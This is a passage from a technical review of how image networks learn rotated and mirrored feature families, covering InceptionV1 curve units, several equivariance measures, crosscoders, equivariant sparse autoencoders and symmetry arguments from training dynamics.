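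| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Older method with the penalty | 0.5% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Four methods without labels | 8% to 17% |

The losses for the two standard ResNet50 networks are 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points. Averaging two separately trained ResNet50 networks loses about 20 points, even after the same kind of matching. A trained network is therefore much more like its own mirror image than like another network trained for the same task, but it still departs measurably from the rule unless training penalises the difference.

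In a VGG11 trained with the penalty, every filter in the first layer either was close to mirror-symmetric or had a mirrored twin. The twins matched less closely when the network was trained on mirrored images without the penalty.

These results cover only flips, and the matching procedure sometimes fails to find the right partner for a channel. Someone could run the same test with quarter turns on the early layers of InceptionV1, where the rotated families are.

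Theory doesn't guarantee that the rule holds in every layer, even if the network as a whole is exactly equivariant. Bökman and Kahl give a case in which an important feature always appears in several orientations within the same image. A network can then detect just one orientation, with no rotated copies of the detector, and its output is still unaffected by rotation. However, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that for any equivariant network of a suitable type, some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant. The proof assumes that the weights are *identifiable*, which means roughly that the function determines them apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the units.

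Shahverdi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the symmetric weights that researchers find in practice. The explanation fits flips better than rotations. A flipped photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog", and standard training includes flipped photographs, but InceptionV1's training did not add rotated copies.

### Selected examples, exceptions and mixed units

Olah and colleagues chose their clearest cases. The four curve units have unusually clean weights and even spacing, and the hue units have a simple circuit that others lack. The diagrams therefore show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* provides a partial check because it shows each unit's connections to the 50 most strongly connected units in the layers before and after it.

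Those connections still omit a long tail of small weights. *Zoom In* notes that even the curve detectors have these weights, and that their function is unknown. Many of the grids, like the weights of the high-low frequency detectors, are products of two convolutions that ignore the ReLU between them. The products can follow the rule even when the network's actual response does not, because the ReLU may cut off activity for one orientation and not for another.

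Units with several functions cause a more serious problem. *Zoom In* points out that if two connected units each have five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 connections between meanings. For instance, layer mixed4c has a unit for cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, so some of the weights into those dog units are for detecting cars. An analyst who compares left-facing and right-facing dog units could mistake these weights for exceptions to the mirror rule.

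Gorton found similar mixtures in the early layers. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not assign to any family, separated into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors. Unit 44 is hard to place in a table of weights between units, although it carries parts of several regular families. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when one side is fur. It separated into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation, so some of what seems odd about the unit comes from combining the two.

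Analysts can apply the rule to features instead of units. If a feature in one layer has direction u and a feature in the next has direction v, the connection between them is the sum of all the unit-to-unit weights, each multiplied by the matching entries of u and v. A family that looks irregular unit by unit might be regular on this measure. The reverse could also happen, since sparse autoencoders also make errors.

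Where the rule holds, it saves a lot of work. Olah and colleagues compare a family to a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program, so a reader who recognises the copies only has to understand the function once. But the copies have to be found first, and this took the researchers a long time. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

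Studying one unit and assuming from the rule that the others match would miss any small exception in them. It is safer to turn the first unit's grids to each of the other orientations and subtract them from the other units' actual weights. Large remainders would mark the connections that need a separate explanation.

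## Finding and measuring families automatically

Researchers found the families in InceptionV1 by inspecting units one at a time, which was slow and covered only one network. Automatic methods can cover hundreds of networks, but most of them test whether a layer as a whole is equivariant, not whether it contains rotated copies of individual features. The sums and differences of Sobel responses in the first section, for example, were equivariant without being copies of each other.

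### An equivariant layer without copies

Take an image of two pixels, p on the left and q on the right, and a layer whose two units compute y₁ = 2p + q and y₂ = p. A left-right flip swaps p and q. Mirrored copies of the units would compute 2q + p and q, and the layer has neither. Yet the flip always changes the two values in the same way:

y₁ → 2y₁ − 3y₂ and y₂ → y₁ − 2y₂.

If p = 3 and q = 1, the units output 7 and 3. After the flip they output 5 and 1, which matches the rule. Applying the rule twice restores the original values, so the rule is an exact action of the flip.

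It works because y₁ and y₂ together determine both pixels. Any layer that preserves all the information in its input can pass the same test, even if its weights are random. This can be true even with a ReLU, because two units with opposite weights output ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the next layer can recover y by subtracting the second from the first.

Shahverdi and colleagues found something close to this in small fully connected networks trained on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. In the second half of training, they penalised outputs that did not respect mirroring. With tanh after the first layer, the networks learned mirror-symmetric filters and mirrored pairs. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, an autoencoder instead learned many pairs of filters that were negatives of each other.

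They then fitted a linear rule that predicts the activations for a mirrored input. In the GELU autoencoder, the typical error was 40% of the size of the activations after the first layer and 11% after the next set of linear weights, which can do the subtraction. The tanh autoencoder's errors at the same two points were 3% and 2%. The GELU network therefore became much more equivariant even though its filters had not supplied a full set of mirrored copies.

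### Fitting a rule to the activations

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this kind of test in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). A researcher records a layer's activations f(x) for many images and f(gx) for the transformed images, then finds the matrix M_g that minimises

Σₓ ‖f(gx) − M_g f(x)‖².

If the error is small on new images, the linear map M_g describes what the transformation does to the layer. A channel that M_g maps roughly to itself is invariant. In a rotated family, M_g would send each member's activations to the next member.

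A small error alone is not evidence of a family, because M_g can be any matrix, including the one in the two-pixel example. Gorton points out that a good linear fit does not show exactly what the network represents equivariantly.

The fit can also be poor when the layer is equivariant. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) built an exactly equivariant set of features that included squares of weighted sums. Expanding these squares gives products of different activations, which no linear map can produce. The fitted maps left errors near 0.7, although the true error was zero.

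### Rotating by a tiny angle

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, chose the rule in advance instead of fitting it. They rotate the image by a small angle t, run the network, rotate the output back, and measure how fast the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [T_t⁻¹ f(R_t x)] at t = 0.

Here R_t rotates the image and T_t rotates the output grids. If the output is a list of class scores, T_t does nothing, because the label should stay the same. The *local equivariance error* is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over images, divided by the number of outputs. It is zero for an exactly equivariant network.

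The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so the total error splits into one contribution per layer:

L(network) = Σᵢ Jᵢ Lfᵢ,

where Jᵢ is the derivative of everything after layer i. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from nonlinearities and from layers that shrink the grid. Both cause *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for the grid appears as a false coarse pattern. The false pattern then moves by the wrong amount when the image moves. In ResNet-50 each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and other geometric changes, so Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause.

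They applied the measure to 410 trained classifiers. More accurate networks had smaller errors, whether or not they were convolutional.

### Matching each channel to a rotated partner

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, search for copies directly. They take one channel's grid for the rotated image and compare it with the rotated grids of all the channels for the original image. The score is the best match:

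E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(f(gx)_c, g f(x)_c′).

The corresponding invariance score compares channel c only with itself. If E is much higher, the layer probably contains separate rotated copies.

The method uses Pearson correlation because the more common cosine similarity depends on the average activation, which differs between layers. In a ResNet-44, cosine scores correlated at 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for Pearson scores. A depth curve based on cosine similarity could therefore be partly an artefact. The method also gave the intended results in tests on two hand-made networks, one with round filters and one with filters that were rotated copies of each other.

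In a seven-layer network trained on handwritten digits, equivariance to quarter turns was much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers. The early parts of large ImageNet networks showed the same difference. Inception-v3 was among the most equivariant before its final layers. These results are good evidence that rotated copies exist beyond the examples researchers picked by hand.

The scores are harder to interpret. The best of several hundred candidates will look somewhat similar by chance, and wider layers have more candidates. Several channels can also have the same best match, which could not happen in a true reordering. Bökman and Kahl's method for flips avoids shared matches by pairing all the channels one to one.

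Because of the pixel grid, Bruintjes and colleagues can test only quarter turns, which don't match the spacing of the curve detectors. In an ideal family of ten, the units are 36° apart, so a quarter turn moves a curve from 0° to halfway between the units at 72° and 108°. Even an ideal family would therefore score below the maximum.

### SEIS and CKA

Two methods from 2026 need neither a matched partner nor a rule chosen in advance. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, arrange a layer's activations in a table with one row for each grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel. They make a second table for the transformed images and keep the main directions of each, which together explain 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds pairs of weighted sums, with weights wᵢ for one table and vᵢ for the other, that correlate as strongly as possible.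 If the correlations are ρ₁ to ρᵣ, the scores are

S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ and S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

A high S_equiv means the spatial layout of the activations can be recovered after the transformation. A high S_inv also requires the same combination of positions to carry the information before and after it. When Lin and colleagues moved, scaled or rotated the activation grids themselves, S_equiv stayed above 0.85 while S_inv dropped sharply. Both scores were close to zero for random activations.

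Schlesinger and colleagues use *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which compares images with one another. They take the dot product of the layer's activations for every pair of images and put the results in a table K. The rotated images give a second table K′. After centring both tables,

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. CKA equals 1 if the tables are the same up to scale.

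The four Sobel units from the first section show why this works for a rotated family. They respond to the full edge with (4, 0, 0, 0) and to the short edge with (3, 1, 0, 0), so the dot product is 12. After a quarter turn the responses are (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0), and the dot product is still 12. Reordering the units never changes a dot product, and neither does any other *orthogonal* transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection of the activation space. A CKA below 1 therefore rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal action, although a CKA of 1 does not prove equivariance.

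### How a rotated family can count as an error

When an image turns, the output grids of a rotated family both turn and change places, as the first section explained. For a filter w and a quarter turn R, *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) writes this as follows:

(w, Rw, R²w, R³w) ⋆ Rx = R(R³w ⋆ x, w ⋆ x, Rw ⋆ x, R²w ⋆ x).

*Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) uses the term *same-equivariance* for the simpler case in which the output transforms exactly as the input does. Gruver and colleagues' implementation of the Lie derivative tests for this case, because it rotates each grid back but leaves the channels in place.

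For the Sobel units, this means comparing (0, 4, 0, 0) with (4, 0, 0, 0). The difference is 1.41 times as long as either response, the largest possible for two responses of equal length without negative values, so a perfect family gets the maximum error. The problem remains for tiny angles, since activity passes gradually from one unit to the next and this shift adds to the measured error.

SEIS has a similar problem because it pairs each channel's activations with the same channel's activations after the transformation. Schlesinger and colleagues tested it on *steerable* networks, which have built-in equivariance and mix their channels when the image rotates. SEIS recognised features when only their grids had rotated, but scored them as destroyed when they followed the network's true rule, which also mixes the channels. Reordered channels should be expected in a ReLU network, since Bökman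 and Kahl prove that if every layer of such a network is equivariant, the transformations between layers must act by permuting channels.

Schlesinger and colleagues also compared the measures on networks that process sets of points in a plane. Lower numbers should mean more equivariance.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation equivariance built in | 1.000 | 0.000 |
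| Trained on rotated data | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The local equivariance error is highest for the equivariant network and lowest for the untrained one. The untrained network does well because its output barely changes with the input. This comparison is a little unfair to Gruver and colleagues because it divides the error by the size of the features, and their definition does not.

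The criticism also mostly doesn't affect the survey of 410 classifiers, because class scores should stay the same when the image is transformed. It matters more for how the error is divided between layers. The total is still correct, because the chain rule holds whatever rule is assumed for the intermediate layers. However, a layer that creates a rotated family is assigned an error that a later layer cancels, so both look worse than they are.

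CKA allows for reordered channels, but it has calibration problems of its own:

- A quarter turn only reorders the pixels of an image, so CKA is exactly 1 for raw pixels with no network at all. A layer can score well just by copying its input.
- CKA hardly responds to aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues shrank the grids of an equivariant network without blurring them first, the true error rose by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed at 0.999.
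- For the equivariant features that included squares, CKA fell to 0.74. This was still far above the 0.007 of a filter that is not equivariant, but a reader could mistake it for a partial failure.

In tiny cases, *normalised mutual information* avoids the problem with squares. It measures how fully the outputs for the original and rotated images determine each other, whatever the rule relating them. Schlesinger and colleagues computed it over all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels. A single Sobel filter scored 0.195 for a quarter turn but 1 for a half turn, which only reverses the sign of its output. The measure doesn't work in a real layer, where almost every pattern of activations occurs just once, so even outputs paired at random seem to determine each other perfectly.

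A shuffled pairing is a useful baseline for the other measures because it gives the score that chance alone would produce. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) uses random subsets for a similar purpose in a measure of dimensionality.

### Depth, training time and augmentation

Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with small random rotations, shifts and changes of size. S_equiv was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell steadily with depth, while S_inv rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten of 200 training epochs. Deeper ResNets gave similar curves, and in a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, S_equiv fell from 0.94 to 0.51.

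Bruintjes and colleagues also found that equivariance to quarter turns fell with depth in their digit network, until a final pooling step averaged over all positions. The decline is fairly credible because the two methods fail in different ways.

The figure of 0.95 is weak evidence about rotated families. Lin and colleagues rotated images by at most 15°, less than half the 36° between neighbouring curve units, so most channels would keep responding to much the same parts of the image. S_equiv then mainly measures how well the grid preserves spatial layout. For the same reason, the early plateau does not show when families appear. Running the channel-matching test on copies of the network saved during training would show this more directly.

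Equivariance does not always decline with depth. In a network that labels every pixel of an image, Lin and colleagues found that it fell and then recovered in the later layers when those layers received direct connections from early ones.

*Data augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of the images, raised both scores. In the deep layers of ResNet-18, S_equiv was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. In the deepest layer, S_inv was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it. Schlesinger and colleagues compared final-layer CKA across tasks that included recognising images, colourizing them, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress. Augmentation raised CKA on most tasks but not on colourization, which they suggest depends more on texture than on position. These gains are largely in late layers, whereas the rotated families of InceptionV1 are in early ones.

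### Group crosscoders

Gorton's *group crosscoder*, the dictionary with 32 blocks per feature described earlier, can compare features one by one, whereas a score for a whole layer can't identify which features belong to a family.

To train it, Gorton applied the 16 rotations, with and without a flip, to each ImageNet photograph. For ten positions per photograph, chosen to favour strong activations, Gorton recorded the activations of mixed3b in every version and followed the same point of the image as it moved. A circular mask kept the points away from the corners. If x₀ is the activation for the original photograph and x is the list of all 32, the crosscoder computes

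f = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

It therefore has to predict all 32 versions from the original alone. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖,

where dᵢ is the column of W_d that belongs to feature i. The second term is the usual penalty of a sparse autoencoder. Each of the 32 blocks in dᵢ has a number for every one of mixed3b's 480 units.

To check whether two features are copies, Gorton rearranges the blocks. With four quarter turns instead of 32 versions, suppose one feature has the blocks (a, b, c, d) and another has (b, c, d, a). Moving every block of the second feature one place to the right, with the last one going to the front, makes the lists equal, so the features are the same except for a quarter turn. The similarity of two features is the best match over all the transformations:

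Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ).

Comparing the blocks within a single feature gave the earlier results on the symmetry of lines and curves.

Gorton then mapped the features with UMAP, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had described by hand. One cluster contained divots and corners, arranged from rounded to angular. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer gave less distinct clusters.

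The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is biased towards the crosscoder because the two maps used different similarity measures. Gorton's measure for the crosscoder ignores orientation, so it groups rotated copies by design, whereas the autoencoder's map used plain cosine similarity, which separates them. The crosscoder's clearer clusters may be due as much to the choice of measure as to the crosscoder itself.

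Gorton also judged the clusters by eye, in one layer of one network, and gave no count of the copies in each family. A useful next step would be to count how many orientations of each feature have a close match and compare this with the count after shuffling the blocks. The line and curve results are more reliable because they don't depend on the map and agree with the symmetry of the shapes.

Before developing crosscoders, Gorton tried recording how strongly each feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder responds to every version of many photographs, then reordering these responses to look for copies. The lists of responses became very long, and Gorton reports no results. This test is in principle more direct because it compares what the features do instead of the weights used to reconstruct them.

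### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder needs more numbers per feature for every transformation added to the group. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the features from the transformation instead. If zᵢ(x) is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction, they assume that

f(gx) ≈ M_g f(x) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) M_g dᵢ.

Rotating the image leaves every feature's activity unchanged and transforms all the feature directions by one shared matrix, M_g. A family of ten curve detectors could then become a single curve feature, with M_g supplying the ten orientations.

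The autoencoder and the matrix M are trained separately. The autoencoder learns to give the same features for every orientation of an image. For a group of repeated rotations, a single M is fitted to minimise ‖f(gᵖx) − Mᵖ f(x)‖² over the number of steps p. This is stricter than fitting a separate matrix for each angle, because two quarter turns have to use M twice.

Erdogan and Lucic report how much variance M explains in the activations of rotated images, and compare this with assuming that rotation leaves the activations unchanged. The last column below, calculated from their figures for quarter turns, gives the share of that assumption's error that M removes.

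| Network | No change assumed | With M | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, drawn shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, drawn shapes | 66.8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

The linear rule works very well for the two small autoencoders. In the three larger networks, most of the activity is the same at every orientation, so the high percentages partly reflect invariance. The rule explains only about 40 to 60% of the part that changes with orientation.

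Erdogan and Lucic tested the features by training simple classifiers on them. Classifiers performed better with features from equivariant autoencoders than with features from ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders, both on drawn shapes and on photographs of galaxies and blood cells. On galaxies, the classifiers using equivariant features matched those trained on the network's full activations. However, equivariant autoencoders usually reconstructed the activations of the three larger networks less accurately than ordinary autoencoders did. In an artificial dataset with known features, equivariant autoencoders recovered more of the true features when these were crowded together, again with worse reconstructions.

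A method that discards orientation has an advantage in classifying galaxies and blood cells, because their type doesn't depend on orientation. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the tasks with drawn shapes did depend on orientation. But the network itself doesn't necessarily use every useful feature, and the poorer reconstructions leave out some of the network's activity.

The method's main drawback for studying natural families is that it imposes the regularity it would need to test. It would assign one curve feature to all orientations even if the network represented some of them poorly, as InceptionV1's individual curve units do, and the gaps would be hidden in the reconstruction error. A group crosscoder keeps a separate feature for each orientation it finds, so a missing copy can still show up as a gap.

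## When symmetric training data yields a symmetric set of neurons

If nothing in a network's training favours one orientation over another, training is as likely to produce a network with a rotated version of a set of features as one with the original set. This symmetry argument is attractive as an explanation of rotated families because it needs no theory of edges or curves. But it concerns the probabilities of different trained networks, so it doesn't by itself explain why a single network, InceptionV1, contains the same feature at many orientations.

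### The argument and its premises

For quarter turns, the argument has four premises:

1. The labelled images are as likely to appear turned as upright.
2. Turning every filter in a network gives another network that the architecture can express.
3. The random initial weights favour no orientation, so a set of weights and its turned version are equally likely.
4. The training rule commutes with the turn. Turning the weights and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step first and then turning the weights.

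Write w for all the weights of a network and gw for the same weights after every filter has turned by 90°. Running gw on a turned image gives the same class scores as running w on the original, because the filters and the image have turned together. (Any later weights that depend on position have to turn too.) If turned and upright images are equally common, the two networks therefore have the same average loss, L(gw) = L(w). The gradient of the loss turns along with the weights, so ∇L(gw) = g∇L(w), and one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

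gw − η∇L(gw) = g(w − η∇L(w)).

Two training runs that start a quarter turn apart therefore stay a quarter turn apart throughout. Since the two starting points are equally likely, the two trained networks are equally likely too.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this for networks of any width and any compact group, including finite groups and the group of all rotations. The proof also covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images. It holds even though a single batch is usually not symmetric, because the rotated version of each batch is equally likely to be drawn.

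*Weight Banding* offers a rough check of the four premises. It describes a simplified image classifier whose last layer reliably develops horizontal bands in its weights. To rule out a bug, the researchers trained it once on images turned by 90°, and the bands became vertical. This suggests that the architecture, the initial weights and the training rule treat the two directions alike, at least for this coarse pattern. It also suggests that photographs violate the premise about the data, because if all four premises held, upright training images would produce vertical bands as often as horizontal ones. Photographs come much closer to meeting that premise for left-right flips than for quarter turns.

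### One unit and four orientations

A very small example shows how little the argument implies about one network. Describe an image patch by two numbers: h, how much brighter its right half is than its left, and v, how much brighter its top half is than its bottom. Four edges, bright on the right, top, left and bottom, are then (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A quarter turn anticlockwise takes each edge to the next. The network has one unit, which outputs ReLU(ah + bv), and its task is to output 1 for every edge. If all four edges are equally common, the average squared error is

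L(a, b) = ¼ [2 + (1 − |a|)² + (1 − |b|)²].

The error is smallest, at ½, for four settings of the weights: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each is a quarter turn from the previous one. The unit with weights (1, 1) detects edges that are bright on the right or the top and misses the other two. Gradient descent with small steps moves |a| and |b| towards 1 without changing the signs of a and b, so the signs of the random initial weights determine which of the four settings it reaches, each with probability ¼.

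All four premises hold here, and the distribution over trained networks is perfectly symmetric. Yet every trained network has a detector for only one orientation and misses half the edges. The only weights that a quarter turn leaves unchanged are (0, 0), which give an error of 1, twice the minimum.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves the corresponding general statement for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. Applying any transformation in the group to a best solution gives a best solution. A best solution is guaranteed to be symmetric itself only if it is the only one. The result doesn't depend on deliberately adding rotated images, so it also applies when the data have a symmetry that nobody has noticed.

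### What an ensemble can guarantee

An *ensemble* makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of networks trained from different random starts. In the example, two of the four possible networks detect each edge, so the average output of a large ensemble is ½ for every edge. This makes the ensemble invariant, even though none of the individual networks is.

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, had already proved this for infinitely wide networks trained on every transformed copy of each image. The ensemble is equivariant at every stage of training, even for inputs unlike the training data. In practice, an ensemble averages a limited number of finite-width networks, so some error remains. The number of networks needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

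Gerken and Kessel tested the theorem on the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied with rotation by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual members. They also trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing at 16 angles, then showed them handwritten digits at the same angles. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the unrotated digit at 15.2 of the 16 angles, compared with 12.8 for single networks trained the same way.

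These results don't explain rotated families. The theorem would still hold if an individual network lacked half the orientations. The infinite-width limit that Gerken and Kessel use also leaves out feature learning. Hajjar and Chizat (2022) explain in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* that training in this limit amounts to fitting a linear predictor to fixed random features. The limit therefore doesn't cover curve detectors that develop during training.

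### From many networks to many units

A single network can come closer to symmetry if it has many units, because their random starting weights cover many orientations. Suppose the edge network sums the outputs of several units. If the initial weights are small, each unit again keeps its initial signs. To answer correctly for all four edges, the network needs both positive and negative a weights, and both positive and negative b weights. To contain a complete family, it needs a unit with each of the four sign combinations. The table gives the probability of meeting each requirement.

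| Units | All four edges answered correctly | All four orientations present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 77% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The network often solves the task before it has a complete family. For example, two units with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) output a total of 1 for each of the four edges. But rotation leaves this total unchanged only for the patches in the training set. For a patch with h = 1 and v = 1, whose brightest corner is at the top right, the total is 2, and it falls to 0 when the patch is rotated a quarter turn.

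Hajjar and Chizat take the number of units to infinity in a way that still allows features to change during training, called the *mean-field* limit. They describe a network with one hidden layer by

f(x) = ∫ a ReLU(b · x) dμ(a, b),

where b is a unit's filter, a is its output weight, and μ gives the share of units with each combination of the two. A random start now covers all orientations exactly evenly within one network. The symmetry argument therefore applies to the units of a single network instead of to many separate runs. If some rotation or reflection T leaves both the correct answers and the distribution of inputs unchanged, the filters b and Tb remain equally common throughout training, with the same output weights.

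This comes closest to deriving feature families from symmetric data, but it applies only to a network with a single hidden layer that learns from unlimited data in infinitely small steps. Hajjar and Chizat say that the symmetry is only approximate at finite width.

The symmetry of the units can also determine what kind of function the network computes. Hajjar and Chizat show that if the correct answer changes sign whenever the input does, the filters b and −b are equally common and have opposite output weights. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, each pair computes a linear function, and so does the whole network. A linear function is also the best that a network of this kind can do on such a task, partly because its units have no constant terms.

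Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024), in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, extend the mean-field result to general compact groups and to units that are themselves small multilayer networks. Their proofs require a bounded, smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. They call a distribution of units *weakly invariant* if the transformation leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged, as with a complete rotated family, and *strongly invariant* if it leaves every unit unchanged, as with a set of perfectly round filters.

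In the limit, training on symmetric data preserves both kinds. If all the filters start out round, none of them becomes oriented, even though training can change every weight. To produce a rotated family, the initial weights must therefore satisfy the premise and also contain oriented patterns, as independent random numbers do.

Maass Martínez and Fontbona tested this with networks of 5 to 5,000 units. Each network learned to imitate a small fixed network with two inputs, and the transformation swapped those inputs. When the fixed network respected the swap, larger networks had more nearly symmetric sets of units after training, and their results were closer to those of networks trained with swapped copies of the data. Ordinary training moved away from symmetry when the fixed network did not respect the swap.

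The families in InceptionV1 are small by comparison. If ten units had independent random orientations, the largest gap between neighbouring orientations would average about 105°, whereas even spacing would leave gaps of 36°. Comparing the largest gap among the ten curve units with 105° would help show whether anything besides chance spreads them out.

### Angles, filter shapes and optimisers

A square pixel grid has only eight exact symmetries, four rotations (including 0°) and four flips. A filter rotated by any other angle no longer fits the grid. For example, rotating a 3×3 filter by 45° moves each corner, which is 1.41 pixels from the centre, onto the horizontal or vertical axis, between the filter's edge pixel and the next pixel outside it. The curve units are related by ten rotations in steps of 36°. Only the rotations by 0° and 180° are exact symmetries of the grid, so the argument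 can hold only approximately for the other eight.

The approximation can still be good. Gerken and Kessel prove that for very wide networks, the ensemble's error at an untrained angle is at most proportional to the distance from that angle to the nearest trained one. With training images at 16 angles, their ensembles gave the same answer for more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations. They also tested a network with built-in rotational symmetry, whose answer never changed over the four quarter turns. With finer steps, its answer stayed the same on average for 7.7 of 8 rotations and 15.1 of 16, because interpolation between pixels introduces small errors.

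Filter shape matters even for quarter turns. A layer with only 1×7 filters cannot contain their rotated versions, which would be 7×1. Padding only two sides of the image, or using a stride of two that samples the grid unevenly, can cause a similar mismatch.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* tests the effect of filter shape with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, all trained on MNIST handwritten digits with random quarter turns. Some ensembles had filters whose shape is unchanged by a quarter turn, and the rest had filters with an asymmetric shape. In one of the asymmetric ensembles, the unmatched corner weights started at zero. This made the distribution of initial weights symmetric, which separates the effect of filter shape from that of initialization. The table shows how many of the four rotated versions of an image received the same prediction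 as the original, on average. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, which was not used in training.

| Filter shape | Initial weights | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric | Symmetric | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric | Asymmetric | 3.91 | 3.66 |

Breaking either premise reduces the invariance, as the theorem predicts. The differences look small, but on a finer measure, which compares the predicted probabilities, the last row was about 12 times worse than the first for digits and 16 times worse for photographs. Even so, the asymmetric ensembles were closer to invariance than the theorem explains. One reason may be that the filters differ from their turned versions only in a few corner weights. The ensemble with an asymmetric start also seemed to become more symmetric during training. This suggests that training may move networks towards a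 symmetric distribution as well as preserve one, but nobody has proved this in this setting.

Whether the premise about the training rule holds depends on the *optimiser*, the formula that converts gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent commutes with every rotation of the weights, because its step is a multiple of the gradient. Adam, a popular optimiser, does not, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. But a quarter turn of a filter only moves weights to different positions, and Adam uses the same formula at every position, so the premise still holds for quarter turns.

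For other angles it can fail. Adam's first step changes all weights by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of their gradients. In the two-weight edge network, a gradient at 20° to the horizontal axis therefore produces a step along the 45° diagonal. Turning the gradient by 45° puts it at 65°, but the step stays on the same diagonal instead of turning to 90°. In principle, Adam could therefore favour some orientations over others even with perfectly symmetric data.

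### Classes with a missing orientation

Real training data often show some objects at many angles and others at only a few. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether a network can learn a symmetry from the first kind of object and apply it to the second. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on MNIST digits at eight angles, but left out the upright version of one digit. All three networks did well on the kinds of images they had trained on but much worse on the missing upright digit, and training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help.

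Perin and Deny's explanation uses the same infinite-width limit as Gerken and Kessel. In this limit, a network predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. The architecture determines the *kernel*, the function that measures the similarity between any two images. Rotating both images by the same angle doesn't change their similarity, so it depends only on the angle between them. The table of similarities is therefore *circulant*, meaning each row is the row above it shifted by one place. A Fourier transform simplifies such a table enough for Perin and Deny to derive a formula for the error.

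According to the formula, the network succeeds if the classes are far apart and the rotated versions of each digit are close together. If the missing upright 5 is more similar to upright versions of another digit than to a 5 turned by 45°, the network is likely to misclassify it. Training on more angles brings neighbouring versions closer together, and this improved accuracy in the experiments. Under the theory, the network can't infer from the other nine digits that rotation doesn't change a digit's identity. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks.

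This conclusion is about recognising whole objects, so the early layers can still contain rotated families. Even if one digit never appears upright, the other digits supply edges and curves at every angle. A network could have a complete set of curve detectors and still fail to combine them correctly for the upright digit. Perin and Deny acknowledge that real networks have finite width and kernels that can change quickly early in training, although the theory matched the networks they tested.

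### What could complete a family within one network

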